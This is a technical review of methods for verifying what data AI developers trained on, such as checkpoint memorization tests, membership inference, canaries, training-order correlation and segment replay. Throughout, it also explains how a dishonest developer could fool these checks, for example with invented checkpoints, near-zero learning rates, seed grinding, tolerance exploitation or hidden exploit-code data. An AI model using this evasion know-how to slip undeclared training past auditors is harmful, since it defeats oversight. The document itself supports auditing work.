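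The developer could create the missing memorization by briefly training each invented checkpoint on the data declared for its segment. Choi and colleagues expect this extra training to move the weights far enough for the verifier to notice, but they did not test this. They also warn that combinations of attacks might defeat tests that catch each attack separately. The tests also would not detect a small direct change to the weights, such as one made to insert a backdoor.

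### Where the trace is faint

The tests work less well late in training, when the learning rate is low. In the last 18 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, the deltas of trained and unseen examples overlapped almost completely. The billion-weight model still showed a clear difference at that stage.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) helps explain this. Most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The weight decay controls how much they shrink. As a result, the current weights are a moving average of past updates. Each new update enters the average with a share equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, and the shares of all older updates shrink accordingly.

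The learning rate in the GPT-2 run peaked at 0.0006 and ended at a tenth of that. With a typical weight decay of 0.1, a 1,000-step segment would contribute about 5.8% of the average at the next checkpoint if trained at the peak rate, and about 0.6% at the final rate. A late segment therefore changes the model much less, though its share of the average doesn't translate directly into memorization.

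A developer could exploit this by training on required data at a learning rate close to zero. The declaration would be true, but the model would learn almost nothing from the data. Something similar seems to have happened by accident with Meta's Llama 3 language models. Meta added mathematics problems at the end of training, and the 8-billion-weight model improved on a mathematics test but the 405-billion-weight model did not. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three steps, with a learning rate falling from 0.0000008 to zero. A verifier testing the checkpoints before and after those steps could hardly have told whether Meta had used the data. To catch a developer doing this on purpose, the verifier should check the declared learning rates as well as the data.

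Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer might also temporarily train at a lower learning rate than declared to hide suspiciously large changes in the weights. They leave open whether this could work without harming the model.

Memorization also depends on how much data a model trains on relative to its size. Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights and measured how well each finished model predicted its own training batches. The advantage on the best-remembered batches shrank as the number of training tokens per weight rose. When the number of tokens per weight was held constant, the advantage was about the same in small and large models.

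This complicates the finding that the tests improve with model size. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 4,300 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 300 for the billion-weight one. The smallest may have retained little because it trained on so much data for its size, and a large model with as many tokens per weight might be just as hard to test. OLMo 2, an open model family from 2024, includes a 7-billion-weight model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, or around 570 per weight. That is closer to the Pythia model on which λ worked than to the one on which it failed. But Bergsma and colleagues measured finished models, and a checkpoint saved just after training on a segment may retain more of it.

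Repeated passes through the data can leave the verifier little to detect, because once a model predicts an example almost perfectly, another pass can barely lower the loss. Choi and colleagues found the usual pattern in both passes of a two-pass GPT-2 run, with the data in a new order each time. They say that the tests may need changes for image models, which often train on smaller datasets many times over.

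Differentially private training might remove the trace of the declared data altogether. It limits how much any one example can change the model and adds noise to the updates, so that nobody can learn much about an individual record from the finished weights. The memorization tests rely on the influence of individual examples, which this method suppresses. Choi and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. A developer could have a sound reason to use differential privacy, such as protecting medical records, so the verifier could not treat its use as a sign of cheating.

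### Evidence from larger and newer models

No one appears to have repeated the λ or data-subtraction experiments on a larger or newer model since 2023, but other researchers' measurements support the underlying memorization effect.

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate the effects of policies. They measured how much a Pythia model improved on a batch between the checkpoint before it trained on the batch and a later one, then subtracted the improvement on held-out text over the same period. For neighbouring checkpoints, this is essentially the average memorization delta. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, including one with 6.9 billion weights, and it depended on the learning rate and the data order. In the 70-million-weight model, no memorization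 persisted. The trends were stable enough across sizes to predict memorization in large models from smaller ones, so a verifier might be able to calibrate the tests with less compute. Since these are also Pythia models, the differences between sizes may again partly reflect the number of tokens per weight.

Much of the trace fades as training continues. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, followed individual batches while training a 1.5-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. The model's predictions of a batch improved sharply right after it trained on that batch, but much of the improvement later disappeared. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the improvement on most of a segment's data is well past its peak when the developer saves the next checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often should therefore make the tests more sensitive, but it requires more storage.

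The best evidence from larger models concerns data order. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model derives from another by correlating two rankings of the training examples, one by how well the suspect model predicted them and the other by when the original model had seen them. If the original developer shuffled the data, the correlation for an unrelated model should be zero apart from chance. The correlations they found were small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but over a million examples a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero.

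They tested Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. A 7-billion-weight OLMo model still had detectable traces of the order of its first pass through the data, even after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens (p < 0.0001). They also trained small models for ten passes, reshuffling the data each time, and could detect the order of many, though not all, of the earlier passes.

A test by Kuditipudi and colleagues exposed a false data declaration, apparently an honest mistake. A 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model was documented as having trained on a version of its dataset with the duplicates removed, but they found strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it had trained on the version with duplicates. Nobody had tried to conceal the error, so the result doesn't show how well the test would work against a developer who expected it.

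### Judging a run by its training statistics

A verifier could also ask the developer to log statistics at every training step, and then check whether they look like those of an honest run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with re-running short stretches of training, and is designed for scientists who want to check each other's models.

The developer publishes the model design, data and training settings before starting. The verifier trains a reference model under the same settings, on their own portion of the data. Both parties record at least 13 statistics for every batch, such as the loss, the size of the gradient and how far the weights moved. The verifier then trains a neural network on the reference statistics to flag unusual stretches in the developer's log.

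A separate check uses a quantity called the effective signal. For a gradient whose entries have mean g and standard deviation σ, it is:

effective signal = g² / (g² + σ²)

If someone sabotages training by reversing the sign of a random share s of the gradient entries, the effective signal falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its normal value. Reversing 10% of the entries leaves 64% of the signal, and reversing 30% leaves 16%. The check rejects a run whose average is below 40% of the reference, so it catches the 30% reversal but usually misses the 10% one.

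Finally, the verifier re-runs ten randomly chosen 50-step stretches of training and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. In the tests, dishonest developers reversed gradients, corrupted some of the training data, or stopped training early and invented the rest of the log.

They scored the system by F1, which combines the share of rejected runs that were dishonest with the share of dishonest runs that the system rejected. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would have scored 0.40.

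| Network | Full system | Statistics alone | Statistics alone, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for particle-physics data | 0.966 | 0.278 | 0.558 |
| Classifier for cat and dog photos | 0.906 | 0.411 | 0.433 |
| Autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input) for handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0.315 | 0.609 |

The full system rejected 4.4% of the honest photo classifiers and none of the other honest runs. Re-running alone matched the full system on two of the networks and did slightly better on the photo classifier.

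To invent the missing part of a log, the dishonest developer repeated genuine statistics with a little noise, and no statistical detector could tell the result from an honest log much better than chance. The verifier could catch these logs by re-running steps only if it happened to pick an invented stretch. The full system accepted 31% to 47% of runs in which a tenth of the steps were invented, 2% to 4% when three tenths were, and none when half were.

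In these experiments, corrupted data was the closest case to a false data declaration. The full system rejected every run that used corrupted data, and for two of the networks the statistics alone ranked corrupted runs as more suspicious than honest ones at least 98% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues did not test runs trained on a different dataset from the one declared.

The statistical check has a more basic weakness than the memorization tests. The developer supplies the statistics and could copy them from a separate, honest run, whereas in a memorization test the verifier computes the losses from the checkpoints. The statistical check also takes far more computation, because the verifier has to train a full reference model. Checking a run took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much computation as repeating it. That may be acceptable for a network that trains in under a minute, but not for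 a large language model.

SciCheck, as described, also does not require the committed stretches to form one continuous run, so a developer could commit to stretches from an honest run and submit a different model. Nguyen and colleagues propose a simple fix for a future version: the verifier would check that each stretch starts from the weights where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the submitted model.

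## Testing for declared data when only the finished model is available

Many verifiers will never see a checkpoint from the middle of training. A company that licenses a model may have only the final weights, and a regulator may only be able to query the model through a website. They cannot compare the model before and after a segment of training, so they have to judge from the final model alone whether it ever trained on the declared data.

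### Membership inference and its error rates

A membership inference test gives each record a score and classes the record as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the average log-probability the model gives to the record's tokens. Easy text scores high whether or not the model trained on it, so most methods adjust for difficulty. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size. Another subtracts the log-probability that a second model, called the reference model, gives the same text. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), one of the strongest methods, uses many reference models, some trained on the record and some not, and checks which group the model being tested resembles more.

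Suppose a verifier tests 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and the threshold flags 380 members and 100 non-members. The true-positive rate is 3.8% and the false-positive rate is 1%. Researchers also report the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate matters more than the AUC when a false accusation would do serious harm.

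The probability that a flagged record is a member also depends on how common members are among the tested records. At the rates above, 79% of flagged records would be members if half of the tested records were, but only 0.8% if one in 500 were. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly reports that LiRA's precision on well-trained models falls from near-perfect to much lower levels when members are rare. For a verifier looking for data subtraction, failure to flag a declared record is almost no evidence that the developer left it out, because the test above misses 96.2% of members.

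### Results on language models

Published scores vary widely, largely because of how researchers choose the non-members. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats a low loss as stronger evidence of membership when the model's next-token predictions were uncertain. On a model with 20 billion weights, this method reached an AUC of 0.743 and found 28.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. But the members were old Wikipedia pages and the non-members were recent ones, which differ in topic and wording. On several benchmarks of this kind, classifiers that use only the text, without the model, have outscored the published attacks.

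The same problem affects a test for verifiers who can see only a model's text output. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give the model the opening of a document, sample many continuations and measure how much they overlap with the document's actual text. On Wikipedia pages split by date, the test reached an AUC of up to 0.64 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models.

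Attacks score lower when members and non-members are comparable. For *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched the two groups on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. They ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68. On pretraining text, the best attack that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.61. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect, and one attack reached an AUC of 0.99 on them with the largest model. Across all attacks that needed no labels, the average AUC was 0.56 at 1 billion weights, 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. Without matching, some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42.

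A stronger attack doesn't remove the difficulty. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to run LiRA with 128 reference models. When the models made one pass through a dataset of the usual size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. For a 44-million-weight model, two passes through half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Changing the random seed could reverse many of the verdicts on single records.

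Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a single document more directly in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty. The original model was an almost perfect reference because its training had used the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents.

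Among documents the model had never seen, one exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. The AUC was 0.767, but the true-positive rate at 1% false positives was only 3.8%. Short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were easier to detect, with a rate of 52% using a threshold set separately for them. Repetition also helped, with rates of 41% for scientific papers inserted four times and 79% for those inserted eight times, although these figures rest on about 100 pairs each.

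It is much easier to tell whether a model trained on a collection than on a single item. Banaei and colleagues calculated that, with an ideal reference model, 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level. A reference model trained separately on the same data in another order needed 14 pairs, while the published checkpoint from before this training stage needed 87.

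Fine-tuning can leave stronger traces than pretraining. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) identified 66.3% of the training examples at a 1% false-positive rate in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using the original GPT-2 as the reference. This is encouraging for verifiers checking for required safety dialogues, but it may not carry over to larger fine-tuning runs. On chat conversations from OLMo 2's own fine-tuning data, the better attacks in OLMo-Detect averaged an AUC of only 0.62.

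### Why a high score does not prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the problem would remain even with much better attacks. An accuser has to show that the test rarely flags a record the model never trained on. For a record x, the relevant false-positive rate is:

FPR = Pr( the test flags x in a model trained without x )

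The probability is over repeated training runs. To estimate it, the accuser would need many models trained just like the suspect model but without x. An outsider can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain a large model many times.

Researchers usually estimate a test's false-positive rate by running it on other records that the model never saw. However, to show that a particular record x was used in training, they need to know how often the test would flag x in models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two rates differ. Suppose half of the models trained without x have a loss of 0 on x and the other half have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on other unseen records. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag x in half of these models, but the false-positive rate estimated from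 other records would be zero.

Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts is also unreliable, because publication changes what other people write. Even if J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne, a model trained on web pages about her books, but on no excerpts from them, would assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version.

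Most of the text Banaei and colleagues inserted came from scientific papers on arXiv, and the model also got better at arXiv papers it hadn't trained on. Those papers gained 0.042 in log-probability per token, while insertion itself added only 0.023. A developer who declared one collection of papers and trained on a similar one could therefore look honest to a verifier who had no matched comparison group.

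Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagined a court case in which an auditor presents records that a membership inference test has flagged as training data, and the accused developer responds with similar records that the model certainly never saw. In their experiments, the false-positive rate on such similar records was up to several thousand times the overall rate. They conclude that the attacks can identify a kind of record the model has memorized, but can't reliably identify the exact record.

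A verifier with a committed dataset can avoid part of this difficulty. If the seed determines a random set of held-out records, as described earlier, those records are comparable with the declared training records by design. A model that trained on neither group should do equally well on both, apart from chance. The verifier can calculate without retraining how large a difference chance would produce.

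Even a weak score is useful when the verifier tests many records. With 10,000 records from each group, the sampling error of the AUC is about 0.004. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the plain log-probability had an AUC of 0.519. That is nearly useless for a single document, but with this many records it would be more than four sampling errors above 0.5. The verifier can also choose the sample after training, so the developer can't prepare only the records that the verifier will test.

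### Canaries, watermarks and extracted passages

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of evidence about a model whose training data is unknown. One is a canary, a randomly generated piece of text that someone places in the data so that its effect on the model can be tested later. Suppose a publisher writes 1,000 random strings, draws one with equal probability and hides it in a web page. After training, the verifier computes the model's loss on all 1,000. If the hidden string has the lowest loss, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If it has the seventh lowest, the p-value is 0.007. In general, for a string that ranks k-th or better among N:

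FPR ≤ k / N

If the draw did not affect the model, the model would rank the N strings the same way whichever one the publisher drew, so the drawn string has a k/N chance of being among the top k. The model might happen to assign one of the strings an unusually high probability, but the publisher is unlikely to have drawn that string. The verifier can calculate the k/N chance from the random draw alone, without retrained models or any other knowledge of the training.

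The canary must be drawn uniformly at random, and it must not influence other text in the way the name Harry Potter did. The unused strings must also stay out of the training data. The formula limits only false positives. A model trained on the canary once may well rank it 400th, in which case the test would miss it.

A developer would also find it harder to refute evidence that a model was trained on a canary. The log-forging method in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* worked for at least 98.8% of the images in a set of handwritten digits, but not for outliers, and a random string used as a canary is an outlier in almost any dataset.

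A watermark spreads the random signal through ordinary-looking text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the text generator is adjusted to choose green tokens slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text also produces more green tokens. Because the key is random, the verifier can calculate the probability that a model not trained on the text would produce so many. Zhang and colleagues cite results in which detection worked when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

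Watermarks would suit required safety dialogues that a regulator generates by computer. They suit a large, varied dataset less well, because someone would have to rewrite part of it. Rewriting 5% of the 8.8 billion tokens in the GPT-2 run would mean rewriting 440 million tokens.

The verifier can also try to make the model reproduce a long passage. If there are U plausible continuations, all about equally likely, and the verifier tries P prompts, the chance that a model not trained on the passage produces it exactly is at most about P/U. With two plausible choices for each of 50 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵ continuations, so the chance of a match in 1,000 prompts would be around one in a trillion. Real continuations are not equally likely, so Zhang and colleagues recommend long, unpredictable passages and short prompts.

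Extraction rarely works for text that a model has seen only once. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA most strongly classed as members, 713 of which were members, and could not extract any with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A successful extraction is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, but the model may have learned it from a quotation or another copy instead of the declared record.

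### The training order as evidence

The order of the training data can serve the same purpose as a random canary, without any change to the data. Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether a suspect model descends from a known training run by correlating the model's predictions with the order of that run's data. Their test needs only the finished model.

The test gives an exact p-value because, for an unrelated model, every shuffled order was equally likely. The verifier could reshuffle the positions 999 times and recompute the correlation each time. If the true order gives the highest of the 1,000 results, the p-value is 0.001. In practice, nobody has to do the reshuffling, because statisticians know how such a correlation ρ varies by chance. For n examples:

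z ≈ ρ × √n

Kuditipudi and colleagues queried the OLMo models on 5 million tokens, or about 78,000 sequences of 64 tokens. With that many sequences, a correlation of only 0.02 is 5.6 standard errors from zero (z = 5.6), which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁸.

The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Four of the exceptions were Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights, and in three of these the fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Subtracting the log-probabilities of an independent reference model cut the number of queries needed about tenfold. The test also worked when they could see only the tokens a model chose, without their probabilities.

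These experiments used a true training record to test where the suspect model came from. A data verifier knows which model is under test but doesn't trust the record. As with the checkpoint tests, a developer who can write the record after training can choose a training order that fits the model, here by declaring that the examples the model predicts best came last. The correlation would then be very high even if the model had never been trained on the dataset.

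Committing to a random order prevents this. If a seed fixed before training determines the order, the finished model should show a correlation with that order only if it, or a model it descends from, trained on at least some of the data in roughly that order.

The developer must not be able to train a model other than the declared one and then choose among many seeds. Trying all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit seed takes little computing power, because each try only reshuffles a list. By luck alone, the best seed should give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a result of 10⁻⁸ would not be evidence that the developer trained with the declared seed. A verifier who has only the final weights can't detect this by checking the starting weights against the seed. The verifier should contribute a random number before training or insist on a far smaller p-value.

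The developer doesn't have to reveal the whole dataset. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the relative order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. The verifier could also test the required safety dialogues separately, provided they were shuffled using the seed. A small group gives weaker evidence, however. For 10,000 dialogues and a correlation of 0.02, z is only 2.

### How much, when and what else

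A positive result shows that the model had some exposure to the declared data, but it may give little information about how much. If a developer trained on a random half of the declared examples, the correlation with the committed order would fall by about half. The verifier would need four times as many examples to get the same z, but the p-value could still be extremely small. To estimate the share the developer used, the verifier has to know how strong the effect would have been in a comparable honest run.

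The final weights also give little indication of when the model saw a particular document. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, documents inserted early had a large initial effect because the learning rate was still high, but at most 21% of that effect remained at the end of the run. Documents inserted late had a small initial effect, of which up to 82% remained. Early and late documents ended up about equally detectable, though this might not hold with a different learning-rate schedule.

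Neither type of test rules out additional training. Banaei and colleagues found that 89% of the average effect survived OLMo 2's full post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A verifier can therefore test the released chat model. But a trace that survives declared post-training would also survive further training on undeclared data.

### Canaries supplied by the verifier

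A verifier could estimate how much of the declared data was used by supplying test documents before training. Suppose the verifier prepares 200 pairs of ordinary documents, flips a coin to choose one from each pair, and has the developer add the chosen documents at random places in the dataset. At the success rate in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the inserted document should gain more than its partner in about 85% of pairs if the developer trained on all the inserted documents, 68% if on half, and 50% if on none. The sampling error would be about three percentage points, so the verifier could estimate the share used to within roughly nine points either way. These figures assume a reference model almost as good as the one in that experiment and an effect of the same size in the model under test.

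The estimate applies to the rest of the dataset only if the developer treats the test documents like any others. A developer who can recognise the 200 test documents could, with almost no effort, train on them and ignore the rest of the declared data. Random strings are especially easy to recognise. Ordinary documents are harder, but the developer will still know which ones they are if the verifier hands them over directly.

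It would be safer for publishers or data suppliers to plant the test documents before the developer collects the data, without telling the developer where they are. The developer might still find some by comparing the dataset with an older copy, or remove some by accident, since routine filters discard duplicates and text that looks like gibberish. After training, the verifier can ask for a Merkle proof that each test document is in the committed dataset. If the developer can't provide one because a filter removed the document, the verifier drops that document from the test. If most of the documents are in the dataset but have left no trace in the model, the verifier has grounds to suspect data subtraction.

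Verifiers can also look for test documents that the model has memorized more strongly than expected. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.023 per token after one exposure to 0.080 after four. A developer who repeated the test documents to be sure of passing might therefore be caught, but one who knew the expected effect could adjust the number of repetitions to match it. The comparison with records held out at random is less vulnerable because it has no special documents for the developer to find. To make every possible sample pass, a developer would have to train on a large part of the declared data.

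## Re-running sampled segments with the declared data

Memorization tests look for traces of the declared data in a model. A verifier who has the developer's checkpoints and enough computing power can check a declaration more directly, by repeating part of the training on the declared data and seeing whether it produces the same weights. This method is called segment replay, and it is the central check in proof-of-learning.

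### Repeating one segment

To replay segment i, the verifier:

1. loads the checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁ and confirms that it matches the developer's commitment,
2. trains it on the data declared for the segment, in the declared order and with the declared settings, which gives weights Ŵᵢ,
3. compares Ŵᵢ with the declared checkpoint Wᵢ.

The two sets of weights rarely match exactly, so the verifier has to decide how close is close enough. Choi and colleagues take their measure from the proof-of-learning literature. It divides the gap between the two end points by the average distance that the weights travelled during the segment:

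error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) / 2 ]

The double bars mean straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences over all the weights. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance ε. Suppose the weights moved 10.0 units in the declared run and 10.2 in the replay, and the end points are 0.5 apart. The error is 0.5/10.1, or about 0.05. Two runs whose weights move equally far but at right angles to each other have an error of 1.41. The maximum is 2, which a developer would get by copying the previous checkpoint and presenting it as a new one.

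Dividing by the distance travelled matters most late in training, when the learning rate is low. A gap of 0.3 is negligible if the segment moved the weights by 10 units, but not if it moved them by 0.4.

A segment is (ε, δ)-reproducible if an honest replay has an error below ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. The verifier can estimate ε by replaying the same segment several times and measuring how much the results differ. If a segment fails, Choi and colleagues suggest replaying it again to confirm that the declared checkpoint is a clear outlier among the results.

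Restarting training takes more than the weights and the optimizer state. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for clients. Each checkpoint in this system also contains the step count, the random number generator state, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the dataset. AdamW keeps two averages per weight, so a full checkpoint is about three times the size of the weights if all the numbers have the same precision.

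The verifier also needs hardware that can train the model. For developers with very expensive or proprietary hardware, Choi and colleagues suggest, as future work, that the developer retrain the chosen segment on their own cluster and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then apply the whole procedure to the shorter segments between these checkpoints. A 1,000-step segment could become 100 segments of ten steps, and the verifier could divide those again until they were short enough to replay.

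### Why a match covers undeclared data too

The weights at the end of a segment depend on every example the developer trained on in it. If the developer mixed exploit code into a segment of news articles, the code changed the weights and the gradients of every news article that followed. The verifier's replay uses only the declared news articles, so it ends with different weights. The verifier can detect this difference without having the exploit code or suspecting that it exists.

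A memorization test cannot do this, because the verifier can test only the examples they have. Replay also works against the other kinds of false declaration described earlier. Choi and colleagues treat replay as the ground truth for any segment that looks suspicious. The next section covers their experiments with added data.

A match is evidence only about the segment that was re-run. Xia and colleagues point out that a false step does not make the later steps false. If a developer trains on undeclared exploit code in segment 10 and on the declared data in segments 11 to 18, only segment 10 will fail a replay, but the final model may still know how to write exploits. Joining two runs together also produces just one false segment, at the join, unless the developer adds invented checkpoints to disguise it.

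A developer could also use the optimizer state to hide the influence of undeclared examples. This state includes running averages computed from earlier gradients, which affect a segment's first updates. If the verifier compares only weights, the developer could submit false averages at the start of an otherwise honest segment. To prevent this, the verifier should also compare the optimizer state at the end of each replayed segment.

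### The chance of picking a false segment

Suppose a run has m segments, r of them are false, and the verifier replays q segments chosen at random. The chance that the first choice is honest is (m − r)/m. If it is, the chance that the second is honest too is (m − r − 1)/(m − 1), and so on. Multiplying q of these fractions gives the number of ways to choose q honest segments divided by the number of ways to choose any q segments, written C(m − r, q)/C(m, q). The verifier therefore picks at least one false segment with probability:

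P = 1 − C(m − r, q) / C(m, q)

When q is much smaller than m, each choice barely changes the proportions among the remaining segments, and the formula is close to a simpler one:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − r/m)^q

Xia and colleagues work out the exact chance for 10 replays out of 200 units, of which 1, 5 or 10 are false. The table extends their example.

| False segments out of 200 | Exact chance | Approximation |
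|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| 10 | 40.9% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 66.0% | 65.1% |
| 50 | 94.8% | 94.4% |

The total number of segments hardly matters if the false share stays the same. If a quarter of the segments are false, ten random replays will find at least one of them about 94% of the time, whether the run has 200 segments or 20,000. Random replay therefore takes little compute to catch large false declarations, but it is a poor way to catch small ones. The chance of picking a single false segment is exactly q/m, the fraction of segments replayed, so the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of finding it.

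The formula also assumes that replay exposes every false segment the verifier picks. If replay exposes only 80% of them, the approximation becomes 1 − (1 − 0.8r/m)^q, and the chance of catching a lie that affects a quarter of the run falls from 94% to 89%.

Verifiers can improve on choosing segments at random if they have a quicker way to identify the ones worth re-running. In the original proof-of-learning scheme, the verifier re-ran the segments in which the weights had moved furthest. Choi and colleagues re-run every segment that fails one of their tests that take less compute, along with a few random ones. They include the random segments because a developer who adds data to every segment increases all the weight changes together, so no segment stands out.

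Guided selection can also make an audit slower. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by how unusual their reported loss changes and update sizes were, and drew part of the sample from the top of the ranking. In 200-step fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion weights, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps on which they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 on which they had skipped the update. They then set the sample size to give at least a 90% chance of picking a false step, and timed the audits on a smaller model. Compared with purely random selection, guided selection cut the median time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% when the false steps were skipped updates. The slowdown is discouraging for a verifier concerned mainly with the data, because skipping an update resembles data subtraction more than altering the learning rate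 does.

### Why the draw must come after the commitment

All of these probabilities assume that the developer didn't know which segments the verifier would replay. A developer who knew could train honestly on those segments and cheat on all the others without being caught. The developer must therefore commit to every checkpoint, including the optimizer state, before anyone draws the sample. The commitment also stops the developer from repairing a false segment after the draw.

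The draw needs a source of randomness that the developer can neither predict nor influence. In the protocol that Xia and colleagues propose, it comes from a public beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The auditor takes the first number published after the developer has committed, hashes it together with the commitment and uses the result to choose the steps. (Their working prototype generates the random number locally instead.)

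Selecting segments by hashing only the commitment would be unsafe, because the developer could change a meaningless detail of a checkpoint, recompute the hash, and repeat until the sample missed every false segment. With 50 false segments out of 200 and 10 replays, about one sample in 19 misses them all, so the developer would need about 19 attempts on average.

### Numerical noise and the room it leaves

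Honest replays differ partly because chips may add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding then changes the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same random seed can produce different random numbers on different hardware.

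Each small difference changes the weights at which the next gradient is computed, so differences can build up over a long segment. The tolerance has to allow for this, and a developer can exploit the allowance. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a segment moves the weights by 10 units, so the verifier accepts a gap of up to 0.5. If ordinary noise accounts for only 0.2, the developer can push the weights another 0.3 in a direction of their choice. They can do this in every segment, because each replay starts from the declared checkpoint, which already includes the earlier pushes. Over 18 segments, the pushes could add up to 5.4 units, more than half the distance that one segment moves the weights.

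Whether such pushes can do harm depends on their direction as well as their size. *OVIG*, the scheme for outsourced training that posts commitments to a blockchain, tests this experimentally and proposes a stricter comparison.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

In *OVIG*, a model owner supplies the data and pays another company, the provider, to fine-tune a model. A committee of auditors replays randomly chosen intervals of the training. At the end of an interval, each auditor has the weights from the replay and the weights the provider declared. The auditor computes the gradient at both sets of weights on the same batch of data, then subtracts one gradient from the other. This gives one difference for every trainable weight, or for a random sample of them.

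The auditor then sorts the differences by size and computes a fixed list of percentiles. For example, the 90th percentile is the value that 90% of the differences do not exceed. Each percentile must stay below a limit, both for the absolute differences and for the differences relative to the size of the gradient. These limits form the boundary. To set them, someone runs a short stretch of honest training, replays it on several types of GPU and records the largest differences. For the tests against cheating providers, the researchers multiplied the limits by three as a safety margin.

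Comparing gradients can reveal a deviation that weight distance understates. If the weights move by a small displacement v, the gradient changes by about Hv, where H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Two displacements of length 0.01 have the same weight distance, but if the curvature is 100 along one and 0.1 along the other, the gradient changes by about 1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

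A displacement in a nearly flat direction is therefore hard to detect. An undeclared example that affects only inputs very different from those in the test batch might move the weights in such a direction. *OVIG* claims to detect only deviations that produce a visible difference in the gradient.

The researchers tested the boundary on a language model with 4 billion weights (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. When they calibrated it on 100 steps without the safety margin, it wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. When they calibrated it on one dataset and used it on another, with the margin, the worst rate was 1.1%. An audit fails if any sampled interval fails, so at 1.1% per interval, an audit of 25 intervals would reject an honest provider about 24% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A verifier should therefore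 recalibrate when the data changes.

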